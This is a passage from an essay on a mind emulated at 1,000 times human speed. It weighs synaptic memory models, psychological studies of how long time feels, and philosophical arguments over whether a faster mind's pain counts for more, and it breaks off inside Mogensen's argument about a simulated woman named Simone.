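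Suppose that the patient stores one memory per waking minute. Benna and Fusi use this rate in their graphs and call it completely arbitrary. At this rate, the patient stores about 29 million memories during the month. The table gives the number of synapses each model needs to keep the first memory until the end of the month. The numbers are rough because they leave out constant factors.

| Model | Retention grows as | Synapses to keep 83 years | Increase needed for twelvefold retention |
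|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, fast learning | log N | 1 followed by 25 million zeros | N to the twelfth power |
| Two states, slowed learning | √N | 6 quadrillion | 144 times |
| Cascade, as simulated in 2005 | N^(2/3) | 160 billion | 42 times |
| Cascade, with 1/t fading | √N | 850 trillion | 144 times |
| Benna and Fusi | N/log N | 600 million | about 13 times |

The last column is for a patient who stays on "fast" for a year, which is a thousand years of simulated time, and wants to remember the operation at the end. If the brain's synapses were simple and fast, no enlargement could help, because it would need 100 trillion to the twelfth power, or 10^168, synapses, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Under Benna and Fusi's model, an ordinary brain has far more synapses than it needs for either the month or the year, provided that it can use them all for the same memories.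 The patient may only need slower processes in each synapse. Twelve beakers cover about 96 years of waking minutes, and fourteen cover about 1,500.

The memory of the operation would still fade. If it fades as 1/√t, it will be about 3.5 times weaker after a year on "fast" than after a month, and if it fades as 1/t, it will be 12 times weaker. A strong memory can come back from a small reminder, but one near the threshold needs an almost complete cue. The patient might recognise the operating room from a photograph but never think of it unprompted.

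### How far to trust the model

Benna and Fusi's estimate, like the earlier counts of synaptic storage, assumes an observer who can read every synapse, which no neuron can do. *Building a realistic, scalable memory model with independent engrams* notes that a good signal-to-noise ratio shows that a memory's trace is still in the network, which is necessary but not sufficient for recall. Retention times from these models are therefore upper limits.

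Benna and Fusi checked their result in a simulated network in which every neuron connects to every other, and found that capacity grew with the number of neurons, not synapses. The neurons in such a network receive nearly the same inputs, so most of the synapses add no independent information. By the N/log N rule, a fully connected network of 86 billion neurons would keep nearly 10,000 years of waking minutes. But neurons in the cortex have only thousands of synapses each, and in *Efficient online learning with low-precision synaptic variables*, a paper for designers of brain-like chips, Benna and Fusi describe capacity as growing almost linearly with the number of synapses per neuron. For 10,000 synapses per neuron, the same rule gives about 1,100 one-minute memories, or 18 waking hours. Real brains presumably do better by using different neurons for different memories, but Benna and Fusi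 say it is unclear how to test their result in a large network with realistic wiring, so the growth rates in the table are more reliable than the totals.

The model also assumes that memories are random and unrelated. In real life, experiences repeat, which reduces how much a person has to store. Someone who already knows what a dentist's waiting room looks like needs to store only what was different this time. But people also spend long periods on similar experiences, which makes earlier memories harder to keep. Fusi gives the example of an artificial network that learns to recognise handwritten 0s and 1s, then 2s and 3s, and so on up to 9. By the end it recognises 8s and 9s but does little better than chance on the rest. If its training mixes old digits with the new ones, it still recognises them all. Similarly, a patient who spent 20 simulated years on law and the next 60 on music would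 have reason to review law occasionally during the music years.

The model's performance also falls drastically if synapses strengthen more often than they weaken, or the reverse. Benna and Fusi suggest that this might be related to the memory loss of early Alzheimer's disease, in which weakening becomes more effective. An emulation with a small error in this balance could seem normal for a week but lose its old memories within a month.

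The direct evidence for the model is thin. People's forgetting often follows a power law, as the model predicts, but the exponent varies so much between experiments that Benna and Fusi draw no conclusion from it. To test the model, they proposed strengthening and weakening a single synapse at random about a thousand times and measuring how long its strength depends on earlier changes. Other simulations support the need for synapses that change at several speeds. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* describes a network whose synapses settle at only one speed, and its capacity grows more slowly than its size. *Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling* (Iatropoulos, Gerstner and Brea, 2025) instead attributes lifelong memories to sleep, when neurons replay past events and prune their connections. If that is right, skipping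 sleep to save time would impair an emulation's lifelong memory.

### What people keep for fifty years

Some human memories last much better than any of these models would suggest. Bahrick (1984), in *Semantic memory content in permastore*, tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, stayed level for as long as 30 years, and then declined again, but large parts of it remained after 50 years. Bahrick called this lasting state "permastore". The better people had learned Spanish originally, the more of it they had in permastore.

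At a factor of 1,000, the early losses would end within about two days of external time, and the 50-year mark would come on the eighteenth day. The late decline might not happen to an emulation, whose neurons would age only if someone programmed them to. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope pointed out that in a similar study of names and faces, the drop after 47 years came when people were in their late sixties, so ageing brains could have caused it instead of elapsed time.

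In Benna and Fusi's model, memories fade continuously, which makes decades of level retention hard to explain. A 1/√t signal should lose more than half its strength between years 6 and 30. Test scores can stay the same while the signal weakens, as long as it remains above the threshold for recall. But gradual fading should have pushed some pieces of Spanish below that threshold between years 6 and 25, and Bahrick estimated that none had a lifespan in that range. The model's slowest process can work like a two-position switch, which is closer to Bahrick's idea that memories move suddenly into permanent storage.

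Repetition is another part of the explanation. Bahrick and Phelps (1987) tested 35 people on 50 Spanish words they had learned and relearned eight years before. Recall ranged from zero to 23 per cent, depending on how easily people had first learned a word and how far apart the practice sessions were, and was best when sessions were 30 days apart. The beakers give a similar result for a single synapse. If the repetitions are too close together, the first beaker overflows, and if they are too far apart, the liquid drains away before the next one. For the patient, 30 days would take 43 minutes of external time.

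Regular use may preserve memory even better. Bahrick, Hall and colleagues (1994), in *Fifty Years of Language Maintenance and Language Dominance in Bilingual Hispanic Immigrants*, tested 801 Cuban and Mexican immigrants and found no sign that they had lost any Spanish over 50 years in the United States. Many presumably kept speaking it, so this is evidence about use more than about storage.

Memories may also survive when people can't recall them. In 1954 the psychologist Richard Atkinson memorised lists of adjectives for his doctoral experiments. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) reports that sixty-seven years later he learned lists made from the same words, half in the old order and half scrambled. He averaged 2.9 correct words in the old order and 1.6 in the scrambled one, although he didn't realise that the words all came from his dissertation.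 The result comes from one man and two lists, and Maxcey and colleagues call it only suggestive. If it is genuine, some of what the patient seems to have lost would still be in the synapses, and a better cue might bring it back.

Old people's memories of their lives don't simply weaken with time either. *Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best*, by Rubin, Rahhal and Poon, reports that older adults tend to recall more from roughly their teens and twenties than from the decades just after. Those years contain many first experiences, and people retell them often, which stores them again. The patient may therefore come out of the month with a clearer memory of being 20 than of being 70. But the human evidence soon runs out, because the patient is 123 after one month and over a thousand after a year.

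### Hanson on ageing minds

Robin Hanson expects a different problem. In *The Age of Em*, he argues that brains, like other complex systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. He thinks that within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire.

Much of the argument is based on software, where programmers find that a large program becomes harder to change with every modification, until it is easier to start again. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire restated the idea on his blog as "Hanson's law of computing" and mentioned human ageing as a possible justification, since older people become less mentally flexible (Lemire, 2015). But, as a reader objected in *Can you think of exceptions?*, a discussion on Hanson's blog, old brains also lose neurons and build up plaques, which would explain the decline even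 if experience played no part. Another reader pointed out that outdated scientific theories disappear only when the scientists who hold them die, which biological ageing doesn't easily explain. That is a fair example of inflexibility, but scientists may also refuse to change sides to protect their reputations.

The memory models give Hanson limited support. In Benna and Fusi's synapse, a long series of strengthening events fills the slower beakers, and later attempts to weaken the synapse have only a passing effect. A habit the patient had practised for 200 years would therefore be very hard to break. But once learning and forgetting balance across the whole network, a new memory starts out just as strong however old the network is. These models describe single memories and barely cover Hanson's concern, which is how skills and assumptions build on one another. If he is right, enlarging memory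 could make the problem worse, because the patient would keep more of the old assumptions.

### Ways to enlarge memory

Adding synapses is the most literal way to do what Moravec asked. Under Benna and Fusi's model, 13 times as many synapses would make memories last 12 times as long. New memories would also be about 3.6 times stronger, because the starting signal grows as √N, where N is the number of synapses. By the earlier estimate, a brain-sized network of simple neurons running 1,000 times faster draws 4 gigawatts, and one with 13 times as many equally busy synapses would draw about 52. Engineers would also have to connect more than a quadrillion new synapses to a working mind without disturbing what it already knows. The new synapses would help only to the extent that they carried independent information.

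Adding two slow processes to each existing synapse would take far fewer resources, if synapses work as Benna and Fusi suppose and the number of synapses isn't the limit. The slowest process needs only two levels, so it takes little storage. New memories would start out about 7 per cent weaker, because their initial strength is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of processes.

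The patient could also divide the network into parts that learn at different speeds and pass memories from the faster parts to the slower ones, as the hippocampus may pass them to the cortex. Roxin and Fusi (2013), in *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation*, calculated that retention improves in proportion to the number of parts. The patient could instead use fewer neurons for each memory. If only 1 per cent are active, and the network changes only the synapses that connect two active neurons, each memory alters one synapse in 10,000 and overwrites far less, but it also contains less detail.

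An outside record avoids overwriting altogether. Hanson expects emulations to keep audiovisual recordings of their lives and to be able to afford a backup copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. A patient with a searchable diary could find the date of any conversation in the century. Looking up an event is different from remembering it, because the patient has to know there is something to look for. A diary also can't restore the ability to play the violin. But a recording is a very good cue, so it could revive memories too faint to return unprompted. Maxcey and colleagues note that people alter their memories each time they retrieve them, and a recording would let the patient check for these changes.

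Selective storage works under all these models, because in each of them how long a memory lasts depends on how many others are stored after it. If the patient stores only a twelfth as many memories, each lasts twelve times as long, whether retention grows as N or as log N. The patient remembers no more in total, but the same number of memories covers a thousand years instead of 83. Choosing what to store is difficult, though. A system can skip what it already knows, as some simple artificial networks do by changing their synapses only after a mistake, but nobody can tell on first meeting a stranger whether they will become a friend. Even with selective storage, an idle mind would slowly lose old memories, because the figure of one opportunity every five seconds comes from neurons that fire together by chance.

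Pausing the program stops that too, since nothing happens in a paused brain. Running it more slowly also makes memories last longer by the outside clock, and it doesn't harm learning. At 83 times human speed instead of 1,000, a memory that survives 83 simulated years lasts a full year outside, but the patient lives only 83 years in that time instead of a thousand. Hanson expects retired emulations to run much more slowly than that, because slow running costs so little. At a thousandth of human speed, the patient could remember the operation for 83,000 years by the outside clock.

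## The free-fall experiment and how long a period feels

How much the patient remembers may also affect how long the century seems. Felt duration is how long an experience feels while a person is having it. Judged duration is how long the person believes or estimates it lasted. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen separates the two with the example of someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five. That person has still had six minutes of pain. Moravec's subjective century has to be a century of felt duration, but nearly all the experiments measure judged duration.

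The best-known experiment on how long a period feels took place at an amusement park in Dallas. People who survive car crashes and falls often say that everything happened in slow motion. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested whether frightened people really see more in each second, as a slow-motion film of a hummingbird shows each beat of its wings.

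### A drop of 31 metres

The brain merges images that reach it close together, usually within about 80 milliseconds. When a disc with a bird on one side and a branch on the other spins fast enough, the bird appears to sit on the branch. Stetson and colleagues built a display that alternated between a number in lit dots and its negative. Anyone can read the number at low speeds, but above a fairly sharp threshold the two images merge into an even glow that looks the same for every number.

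The researchers first found each person's threshold on the ground by shortening the cycle 6 milliseconds at a time until the person failed three times in a row. The average threshold was 47 milliseconds for 13 people tested by day and 33 milliseconds for seven tested at night. They then strapped the display to the person's forearm, set it 6 milliseconds faster than that person could read, and winched them up a tower. The person fell backwards 31 metres in 2.49 seconds and tried to read the number before landing in a net. The researchers excluded one participant because she kept her eyes closed for the whole fall.

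Seven of the participants also estimated how long the fall took. After watching somebody else drop, they imagined their own fall and timed it with a stopwatch. After falling, they timed it again from memory. Their average estimate rose 36 per cent, from 2.17 seconds to 2.96.

If fear had slowed everything down by that much, a display with a 41-millisecond cycle would have looked like one with a 56-millisecond cycle, which the daytime group could easily have read. Stetson and colleagues calculated that people should then have scored 79 per cent while falling, but the people who fell scored far less, and no better than a comparison group who did the same test without falling.

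The researchers concluded that time had not slowed down as a whole, since people's estimates of the fall's length had grown while their eyesight had stayed the same. They suggested that the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotional memory, had helped store the fall in unusual detail. A person who later remembered so much of it would assume the fall had taken longer.

The eyesight result is fairly strong, but the memory explanation is only a guess, as Stetson and colleagues acknowledged. They didn't measure how much anyone remembered of the fall. The 36 per cent figure also depends on seven people and an odd comparison between their estimates of their own fall and of an imagined one. The real fall took 2.49 seconds. People overestimated their own fall by 19 per cent and underestimated the imagined one by 13 per cent, so about two-fifths of the difference comes from the underestimate.

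Detailed memories can't be the whole explanation either. *The mind's clock in sport* describes a study in which novice skydivers who were more frightened later gave longer estimates of how long the jump lasted, while those who were more excited gave shorter ones. A first parachute jump is presumably as memorable for someone who enjoys it as for someone who is frightened.

### Faster thoughts

Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, argues that people in sudden danger really do experience the world as slow, because they think faster. He relies on surveys by Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti, who asked people about times they had nearly died. In the 1976 survey of 85 people, 75 per cent said time had slowed down and 68 per cent said their thoughts had speeded up. One respondent was a jet pilot whose plane had launched badly. In about three seconds, he recalled more than a dozen actions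 needed to save it.

Arstila thinks the memory explanation predicts the opposite of what people report. If a person had the usual number of thoughts during a fall and later overestimated how long it lasted, they should remember thinking slowly. The person might have invented the extra thoughts afterwards, but that would not explain how people like the pilot did so much in the time they had.

He also has several objections to the experiment:

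- The fall may not have been frightening in the right way. Noyes and Kletti describe a reaction to sudden mortal danger, whereas the participants put on harnesses, rode up a tower and waited. Those who gave estimates had also just watched someone land safely.
- Stetson and colleagues don't report asking whether the fall happened in slow motion. They do mention people saying that it "seemed to take a very long time", but that is a remark about its length.
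- People tend to underestimate how long a task will take before they do it, which could account for the short imagined falls.
- The flicker test measures an early stage of vision, which can separate images about 50 milliseconds apart. Recognising words and other complex things has a slower limit of around 200 milliseconds. Thinking could speed up without any change in the early stage.

The last objection is the most important. If someone saw more images per second but thought no faster, the world might even seem to rush by, as it does in a film with very quick cuts.

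To explain how thought could speed up, Arstila points to the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells that supplies much of the brain with norepinephrine. It reacts to important events within 100 to 150 milliseconds, and its activity makes people's responses faster and more accurate. This makes some acceleration plausible, but nothing like the hundredfold increase that the geologist Albert Heim reported in 1892 after collecting accounts from climbers who had fallen. Nobody has measured how fast people think during an accident, and the survivors in all these surveys described it from memory.

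In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, Phillips (2013) argues more generally that people never perceive how long something lasts in absolute terms, only how long it lasts compared with other things, including their own thoughts. Suppose a climber falls for one second and says it felt like ten. It would be strange if her experience had lasted ten seconds, since she might have been unconscious the moment she hit the ground. For Phillips, her experience lasted one second and contained as much thinking as she would normally do in ten. This also explains why people say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. They noticed a change in the speed of one relative to the other, which they can describe either way.

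The same reasoning resolves an apparent contradiction in Moravec's claim. The patient's experience can last one month by the clock and still be 83 years long relative to the thoughts in it.

Some evidence suggests that danger affects people's sense of time during the event, before they have a finished memory of it to consult. Phillips cites a 1961 experiment in which people moving towards or away from a precipice had to say when five seconds had passed. They said so after 3.37 seconds when moving towards it and after 4.22 seconds when moving away. But other experiments have had different results, as the title of *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* indicates. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, adds evidence from dangerous outdoor sports that require great skill. If people can learn to experience time as slow, the experience may not depend on surprise.

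The free-fall study shows that a person can judge a period to be longer without seeing any more during it. It doesn't rule out faster thinking, and a stronger test would measure how quickly people think while they fall.

### Knowing that someone will ask

People judge how long a task took differently if they know beforehand that they will be asked. They pay attention to the time as they work, and their answer is called a prospective judgement. If the question comes as a surprise afterwards, the answer is a retrospective judgement. Researchers can usually get only one retrospective judgement from each person, because after the first question people expect another.

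Many psychologists think prospective and retrospective judgements depend on different abilities. In a prospective judgement, people keep something like a running count, and they miss part of it when they are busy. In a retrospective judgement, they have no count, so they work out the length from what they remember. The patient would make prospective judgements while waiting for a reply from the outside world and retrospective ones when looking back on the month.

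Block and Zakay (1997), in *Prospective and retrospective duration judgments*, combined 20 experiments and found that prospective judgements were longer and varied less than retrospective ones. Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *How Cognitive Load Affects Duration Judgments*, analysed 117 experiments and found that having more to do or to keep in mind made prospective judgements shorter and retrospective ones longer. This is what one would expect if prospective judgements depend on attention and retrospective ones on memory.

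A large recent study, *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* (Nicolaï, Chaumon and van Wassenhove, 2024), failed to find the same pattern. It used data collected online during the Covid-19 pandemic. People watched a series of letters for 45 or 90 seconds and had to say whether each letter matched the one before it (the easy version) or the one three places back (the hard version). They then estimated how long the series had lasted. Each person's first estimate was retrospective, because they weren't expecting the question, and all later ones were prospective. The analysis covered 994 retrospective estimates and nearly 14,700 prospective ones.

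If the earlier analysis was right, the hard version should have pushed the two kinds of estimate in opposite directions. Its effects on the two differed by only 2 per cent of the true duration, or less than a second in a 45-second series. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −3 to 7 per cent, so there may have been no difference. The length of the series mattered more. Retrospective estimates were shorter than prospective ones by 9 per cent of the true duration for the 45-second series and longer by 7 per cent for the 90-second series.

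*The effect of attention and working memory* also supports the prospective half of the earlier finding. People's prospective estimates of periods between 30 and 90 seconds became shorter as a similar letter task became harder. The retrospective half matters more for the patient, though, and the letter task may be a poor test of it. To do the task well, people have to keep replacing old letters in short-term memory with new ones, and they have no reason to remember any of them afterwards. The hard version therefore takes more effort but doesn't necessarily leave more to remember.

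Nicolaï and colleagues also asked how fast time had seemed to pass. The odds of answering "very slow" were about four times higher when people knew the question was coming. That fits the common experience that time drags when you watch a clock, but the surprise question always came first, so people may also have been tired of the letters by the time they answered the expected one.

### Amount or variety

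Robert Ornstein suggested in *On the Experience of Time* (1969) that a past period seems longer the more room its memories take up. In one of his experiments, people listened to tapes of equal length and judged the ones with more sounds to be longer.

Richard Block and Marjorie Reed challenged this in *Remembered Duration* (1978). They had some people think about the meaning of words and others attend only to the words' appearance. Those who thought about meaning remembered more words, but they didn't judge the period to be longer. A period did seem longer when people switched between the two tasks than when they did only one. Block and Reed concluded that remembered length depends on how much change a person remembers, rather than on how many items they stored.

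If they are right, the patient can't make the century seem longer in retrospect just by storing more in memory. Eighty-three years in the same simulated library might seem short even to someone who could recite every book. Years that included three careers and several cities would seem longer, if the patient could still remember the differences between them.

All these experiments lasted minutes, and people may judge longer periods differently. According to *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, one study of retrospective judgements found that people tended to overestimate periods under 15 minutes and underestimate those between 15 and 90 minutes.

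### Months without a clock

The longest periods that people have judged without clocks were spent in caves. In July 1962 the French geologist Michel Siffre went into a cave in the Alps without a watch. He told Joshua Foer in *Caveman* (2008) that when his team called him back to the surface on 14 September, he thought it was 20 August. In 1989 the Italian designer Stefania Follini spent about 130 days in a cave in New Mexico and guessed that it had been two months. The Spanish climber Beatriz Flamini spent 500 days in a cave near Granada, apart from about a week in a tent when her equipment failed. When she came out in April 2023, she thought she had been there for 160 to 170 days.

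People seem to underestimate how long they have been in a cave even when they have company. In 2021, the explorer Christian Clot and 14 volunteers spent 40 days together in a cave in the Pyrenees for a project called Deep Time, and they estimated that about 30 days had passed.

| Stay | Actual length | Estimate | Estimate as a share of the actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siffre, 1962 | 60 days | 35 days | 58 per cent |
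| Follini, 1989 | 130 days | about 60 days | 46 per cent |
| Deep Time group, 2021 | 40 days | about 30 days | 75 per cent |
| Flamini, 2021–2023 | 500 days | 160 to 170 days | about 33 per cent |

These people knew that someone would ask them for the date, but nobody can attend to the passing of time for months. Their estimates must have depended largely on memory, and days in a cave are much alike. If the patient underestimated 83 years by the same proportion as Flamini underestimated her stay, those years would seem like about 27.

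Sleep patterns, as well as memory, could explain why people in caves lose track of time. People without daylight often stay awake longer than usual, so if they count days by the times they have slept, they will count too few. In *On the Perception of Time During Prolonged Temporal Isolation* (1985), Jürgen Aschoff reported on volunteers who lived alone in rooms without clocks or windows. Those who stayed awake longer each day also waited longer before saying that an hour had passed, but their judgements of periods up to two minutes didn't change in the same way. Siffre's sense of short periods did change, since he took five minutes to count to 120 when trying to count one number per second. The cave stays are therefore good evidence that people lose track of months, but weaker evidence that they do so because they have stored too few memories.

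### A century that leaves little behind

Henry Molaison, known to psychologists as H.M., could hardly form new long-term memories. In *Time Reproductions by H.M.* (1973), Whitman Richards had him reproduce periods of up to five minutes. He did well up to about 20 seconds, but his reproductions of longer periods were much too short. Richards extended the trend and calculated that a year might seem to H.M. like three hours. At that rate, 83 years would seem like ten and a half days. This is one patient, and extrapolating from five minutes to a year is very speculative, but it gives an idea of how short a century might seem to someone who remembered none of it.

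A mind that forgets gradually would be somewhere in between. The mind in the earlier example, which loses 1 per cent of its stored memories each year, would hold about 57 years' worth of memories after its first month on "fast" and about 100 years' worth after a full year. If a past period seems as long as the memories it leaves, the whole thousand simulated years would seem less than twice as long as the first 83. If the mind lost only 0.1 per cent a year, it would hold about 80 years' worth of memories after the month and about 630 after the year.

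Moravec wanted more long-term memory because the century would be long. The evidence on retrospective judgement suggests that the century may seem long afterwards only if the patient has enough memory to keep its varied parts. An enlarged memory would then affect both what the patient knows and how long the patient seems to have lived.

But forgetting most of a life doesn't make it short. The person in Mogensen's example had six minutes of pain whatever they believed about it, and a patient who forgot most of the century would still have lived through it day by day. Most people remember little from before they were five, but they don't conclude that those years were brief. A patient whose memory hadn't been enlarged could look at a calendar, and would probably know that 83 years had passed and be surprised that it didn't seem that long.

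### When everything speeds up together

These studies can't show directly how time would feel to an emulation, because its vision, thought, attention and memory would all speed up by the same factor. None of the people studied had a brain that ran faster as a whole. Fear may speed up thought without speeding up vision, and a cave removes daylight while the body's clock continues. In both cases, people notice that one thing has changed relative to another.

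Phillips considers a thought experiment much closer to this case. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. If people perceive only relative durations, someone there would have the same experience of time as their counterpart on ordinary Earth. By the same reasoning, an emulation in a simulated world that runs at its own speed would notice nothing unusual, whether it lived through a simulated afternoon or 83 simulated years. But Peacocke used the example to argue that people also perceive absolute durations. If he is right, the emulation's afternoon might feel different from an ordinary one. Asking the emulation would not show which view is right, because its program goes through the same steps at any speed and gives the same answer.

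If the patient looks at the outside world instead, it should appear extremely slow, at least at first. Arstila argues that people notice a change in their own speed only if it happens faster than they can adapt to it. That is why coffee, which acts gradually, doesn't make the world seem slow. Moravec's control would change the patient's speed at once, so the slowness would be obvious, but after some simulated weeks or months the patient might come to see nearly motionless people as normal.

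A patient at the "fast" setting would easily pass the free-fall test, because each of the alternating numbers would stay visible for many subjective seconds. Research on animals shows that passing the test wouldn't prove that the patient felt more time going by.

### Animals with faster eyes

A light that flickers fast enough looks steady. The rate at which this happens, the critical flicker-fusion frequency, differs greatly between species. Mogensen gives it as about 60 hertz (flashes per second) for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher (a small songbird), and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. The assassin fly has the fastest known light-sensitive cells. Its nervous system can process an image and prepare a response in 6 to 9 milliseconds, while a human's light-sensitive cells take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin sending a signal.

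The free-fall study gives a reason to doubt that these animals live through more time than people do, because people's estimates of how long the fall lasted grew while their ability to read the flicker stayed the same. If experience scaled with flicker rate, a flycatcher would get 2.4 years of it from each calendar year, and some flies nearly six. In the same study, the people tested at night could read a display flickering about 40 per cent faster than those tested by day could, presumably because the lights stood out better in the dark, but nobody thinks that the night group's seconds felt 40 per cent longer.

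The precision of timing also differs between one person's senses. People can hear a gap of two or three milliseconds in a noise, much shorter than any gap they can see in a light. If sharper timing meant more felt time, the same period would feel longer to a person when heard than when seen.

A better argument for the animals is that experience may come in separate frames, like a film, and that how long a period feels depends on how many frames go by. This is close to von Baer's idea that people measure time by how quickly they take in impressions. Mogensen describes a modern version by the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme, in which each frame feels like one unit of time. Some evidence for it comes from the brain's alpha rhythm, an electrical rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second that some researchers think sets the frame rate. In one experiment, speeding up this rhythm with a weak current through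 the scalp made people judge sounds or other signals to be longer, and slowing it down made the signals seem shorter.

Even if this theory is correct, the flicker rate isn't a count of frames. In humans, flicker fusion suggests a limit of about 17 milliseconds, the alpha rhythm suggests a frame of about 100, and another experiment that Mogensen cites suggests a processing window of about 450. These can't all be the length of one frame, and an animal's flicker rate gives only the first. A dragonfly, if it has experiences at all, could have very fast eyes and still update the rest of its mind no faster than a person does.

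Arstila and Phillips's theory is even harder to apply to animals because it measures events against the thoughts that accompany them, and Mogensen points out that there may be no common unit for comparing how much very different minds think. But an emulation has the same kind of thoughts as its original brain, in the same order. At a factor of 1,000, the emulation's flicker limit rises from 60 hertz to 60,000, and its alpha rhythm, processing windows and thoughts also speed up a thousandfold. All these theories therefore imply that the patient experiences 83 years in a month, even though they differ on how long a period feels to a fly.

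## Simone's life run at different speeds: whether a faster mind's pain lasts longer

If the patient had a toothache throughout the month on "fast", it would last 83 years of simulated time. Even if the patient experiences all 83 years, it is still unclear whether the toothache should count as much as a month of toothache in an ordinary person or as much as a lifetime of it.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, argues that if a program that can hold a conversation has experiences at all, they must run at the program's speed. Suppose you talk for 20 minutes to an emulation running at half speed. Its program goes through ten minutes' worth of brain activity. If its experience kept to the usual pace, the emulation would finish experiencing the conversation after ten minutes, before you had said the second half. On the same assumption, an emulation running 1,000 times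 faster than a brain would answer questions long before it experienced hearing them. Philosophers disagree about whether the 83 years such an emulation would experience in a month count morally for more than a month of ours.

### Four years in prison

The usual answer is that a faster mind's pain does last longer. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate a principle of subjective rate of time, which holds that where the length of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say that they do not argue for the principle.

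They use "subjective duration" to mean something close to simulated time, rather than how long an experience seems to a person. A stimulant can make someone's thoughts race until an hour seems like three, but it probably does little to change how fast the neurons carry out their basic operations. In their view, that person has still lived through only an hour.

In their example, an emulation commits a crime and is sentenced to four years in prison. If it runs 1,000 times faster than a human, four years by the court's clock would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four years by the prisoner's clock would be over in 35 hours. Neither sentence looks right, partly because prison serves several purposes that call for different measures of time. If the court wants the prisoner to suffer in proportion to the crime, or to have time to reform, the prisoner's clock seems the better measure. If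 it wants to keep the public safe for four years, 35 hours is too short. The court could avoid the conflict by running the prisoner at human speed.

In her 2013 blog post *Enhanced punishment*, Roache considered speeding up offenders' minds as a way to lengthen their sentences. She wrote it after a British court gave a couple life sentences, with a minimum of 30 years, for murdering a four-year-old boy. If the state uploaded such offenders and ran their minds a million times faster than normal, they could serve 1,000 years in under nine hours, at far less cost to taxpayers than keeping them alive for a millennium. A few more hours would allow centuries of rehabilitation. At Moravec's factor of 1,000, the millennium would take a year and the couple's 30-year minimum would take 11 days.

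Roache later added a note that she does not advocate these punishments. She also doubted that anyone would ever settle whether uploading moves a person into a computer or copies them. If it copies them, the state would be punishing a new person for someone else's crime. One reader objected that years unpleasant enough to count as a punishment would be psychological torture. Another pointed out that a state could already inflict more suffering with whips and racks, but has chosen not to.

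She also suggested designing prisons where time passes as slowly and monotonously as possible. By Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, speeding up a prisoner's mind lengthens the sentence, but boredom does not. The accelerated sentence is horrifying only if something like their principle holds. If only clock time counted, a sentence experienced as 1,000 years of hard labour would be less than a day's punishment.

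### Clock time multiplied by speed

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list duration as one of several ways in which the amount of conscious experience can vary, and define it as "wall-clock time × speed of computation". The same multiplication turns Moravec's month into 83 years. They add that running a computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience, and that running it twice produces twice as much. They offer these propositions tentatively, for discussion.

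If subjective time counts, speed and the number of emulations are interchangeable. One emulation running for a month at 1,000 times human speed has as much experience as 1,000 emulations running for a month at human speed. If clock time counts instead, the 1,000 slower emulations together have 1,000 times as much experience as the fast one.

The same idea came up in an online discussion, *Sentience and clock speed*, which Tomasik (2011) began by quoting the prison example. Pablo Stafforini suggested that a faster computer fits the same quantity of pain into less time, because the program is the same. Tomasik agreed, arguing that if an algorithm for happiness has 20 steps, running them matters equally at any speed. On this view, a fast mind's pain is urgent only because the mind runs so many steps before help arrives.

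Tomasik also considered animals, citing a theoretical estimate that a mouse's neurons fire 6.18 times a second on average and a human's 1.68 times. If welfare scaled with firing rate, a minute of a mouse's pain would count 3.7 times as much as a minute of ours, though he doubted that firing rate is a good measure of the speed of experience. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has estimated a 70 per cent chance that species' experience of time differs in morally relevant ways.

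For digital minds the differences could be millions of times larger. Mogensen points out that Shulman and Bostrom cite speed as one reason to think such minds could one day have the vast majority of all welfare. He thinks the assumption behind this is much less secure than it looks.

### Simone's recorded life

Mogensen tests the assumption on an imaginary woman called Simone. From her birth, tiny probes record everything that happens in her nervous system, down to the molecules. After her death, engineers use the recordings to simulate her whole life on computers running at different speeds, so that some runs finish in less than an hour and others take decades. Mogensen grants functionalism for the sake of argument, so each run produces a new person who has all of Simone's experiences, and each life feels exactly the same from the inside.

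Many people conclude that these lives are equally good, at least in their pleasures and pains. If so, clock time can't be what counts, because it differs enormously between the runs. The best explanation would be that subjective time counts, since it is the same in all of them.

Mogensen is willing to accept this explanation if the lives are equally good, but he sees no good reason to believe that they are. Suppose that Simone lived for 80 years and had severe back pain for ten of them. In a one-hour run, the back pain lasts seven and a half minutes. Mogensen can agree that the woman in this run goes from doctor to doctor for what she experiences as ten years, but he denies that this settles how bad the pain was for her.

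He wants to put the burden of proof on people who count subjective time, but he does not claim to have proved that clock time is the right measure. He examines two arguments they might give about Simone. One starts from the premise that she cannot tell the runs apart, and the other from the premise that every run performs the same computation.

### Two seconds matched with one

Nobody lives through two of the runs and compares them, so it isn't obvious what "Simone can't tell them apart" means. The natural interpretation is that if we pair each moment of one life with a moment of the other, she couldn't tell which of the two she was in.

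The result depends on how we pair moments in the two lives. If we pair them by the clock, the difference is easy to notice, because ten minutes after the start the person in the one-hour run is 13 years old and the original Simone is a newborn. If we pair them by stage of life, every pair matches, but this assumes that stage of life is the right way to line up the two lives, which is the point in dispute.

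A defender of subjective time could avoid choosing. Two experiences are indistinguishable, on this proposal, if there is any one-to-one pairing under which nobody could tell the members of a pair apart. Mogensen answers with a very simple mind that has no memory beyond a few milliseconds and feels one constant pain. In one case the mind exists for one second, and in the other for two. He pairs their moments by the rule

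f(t) = 2t

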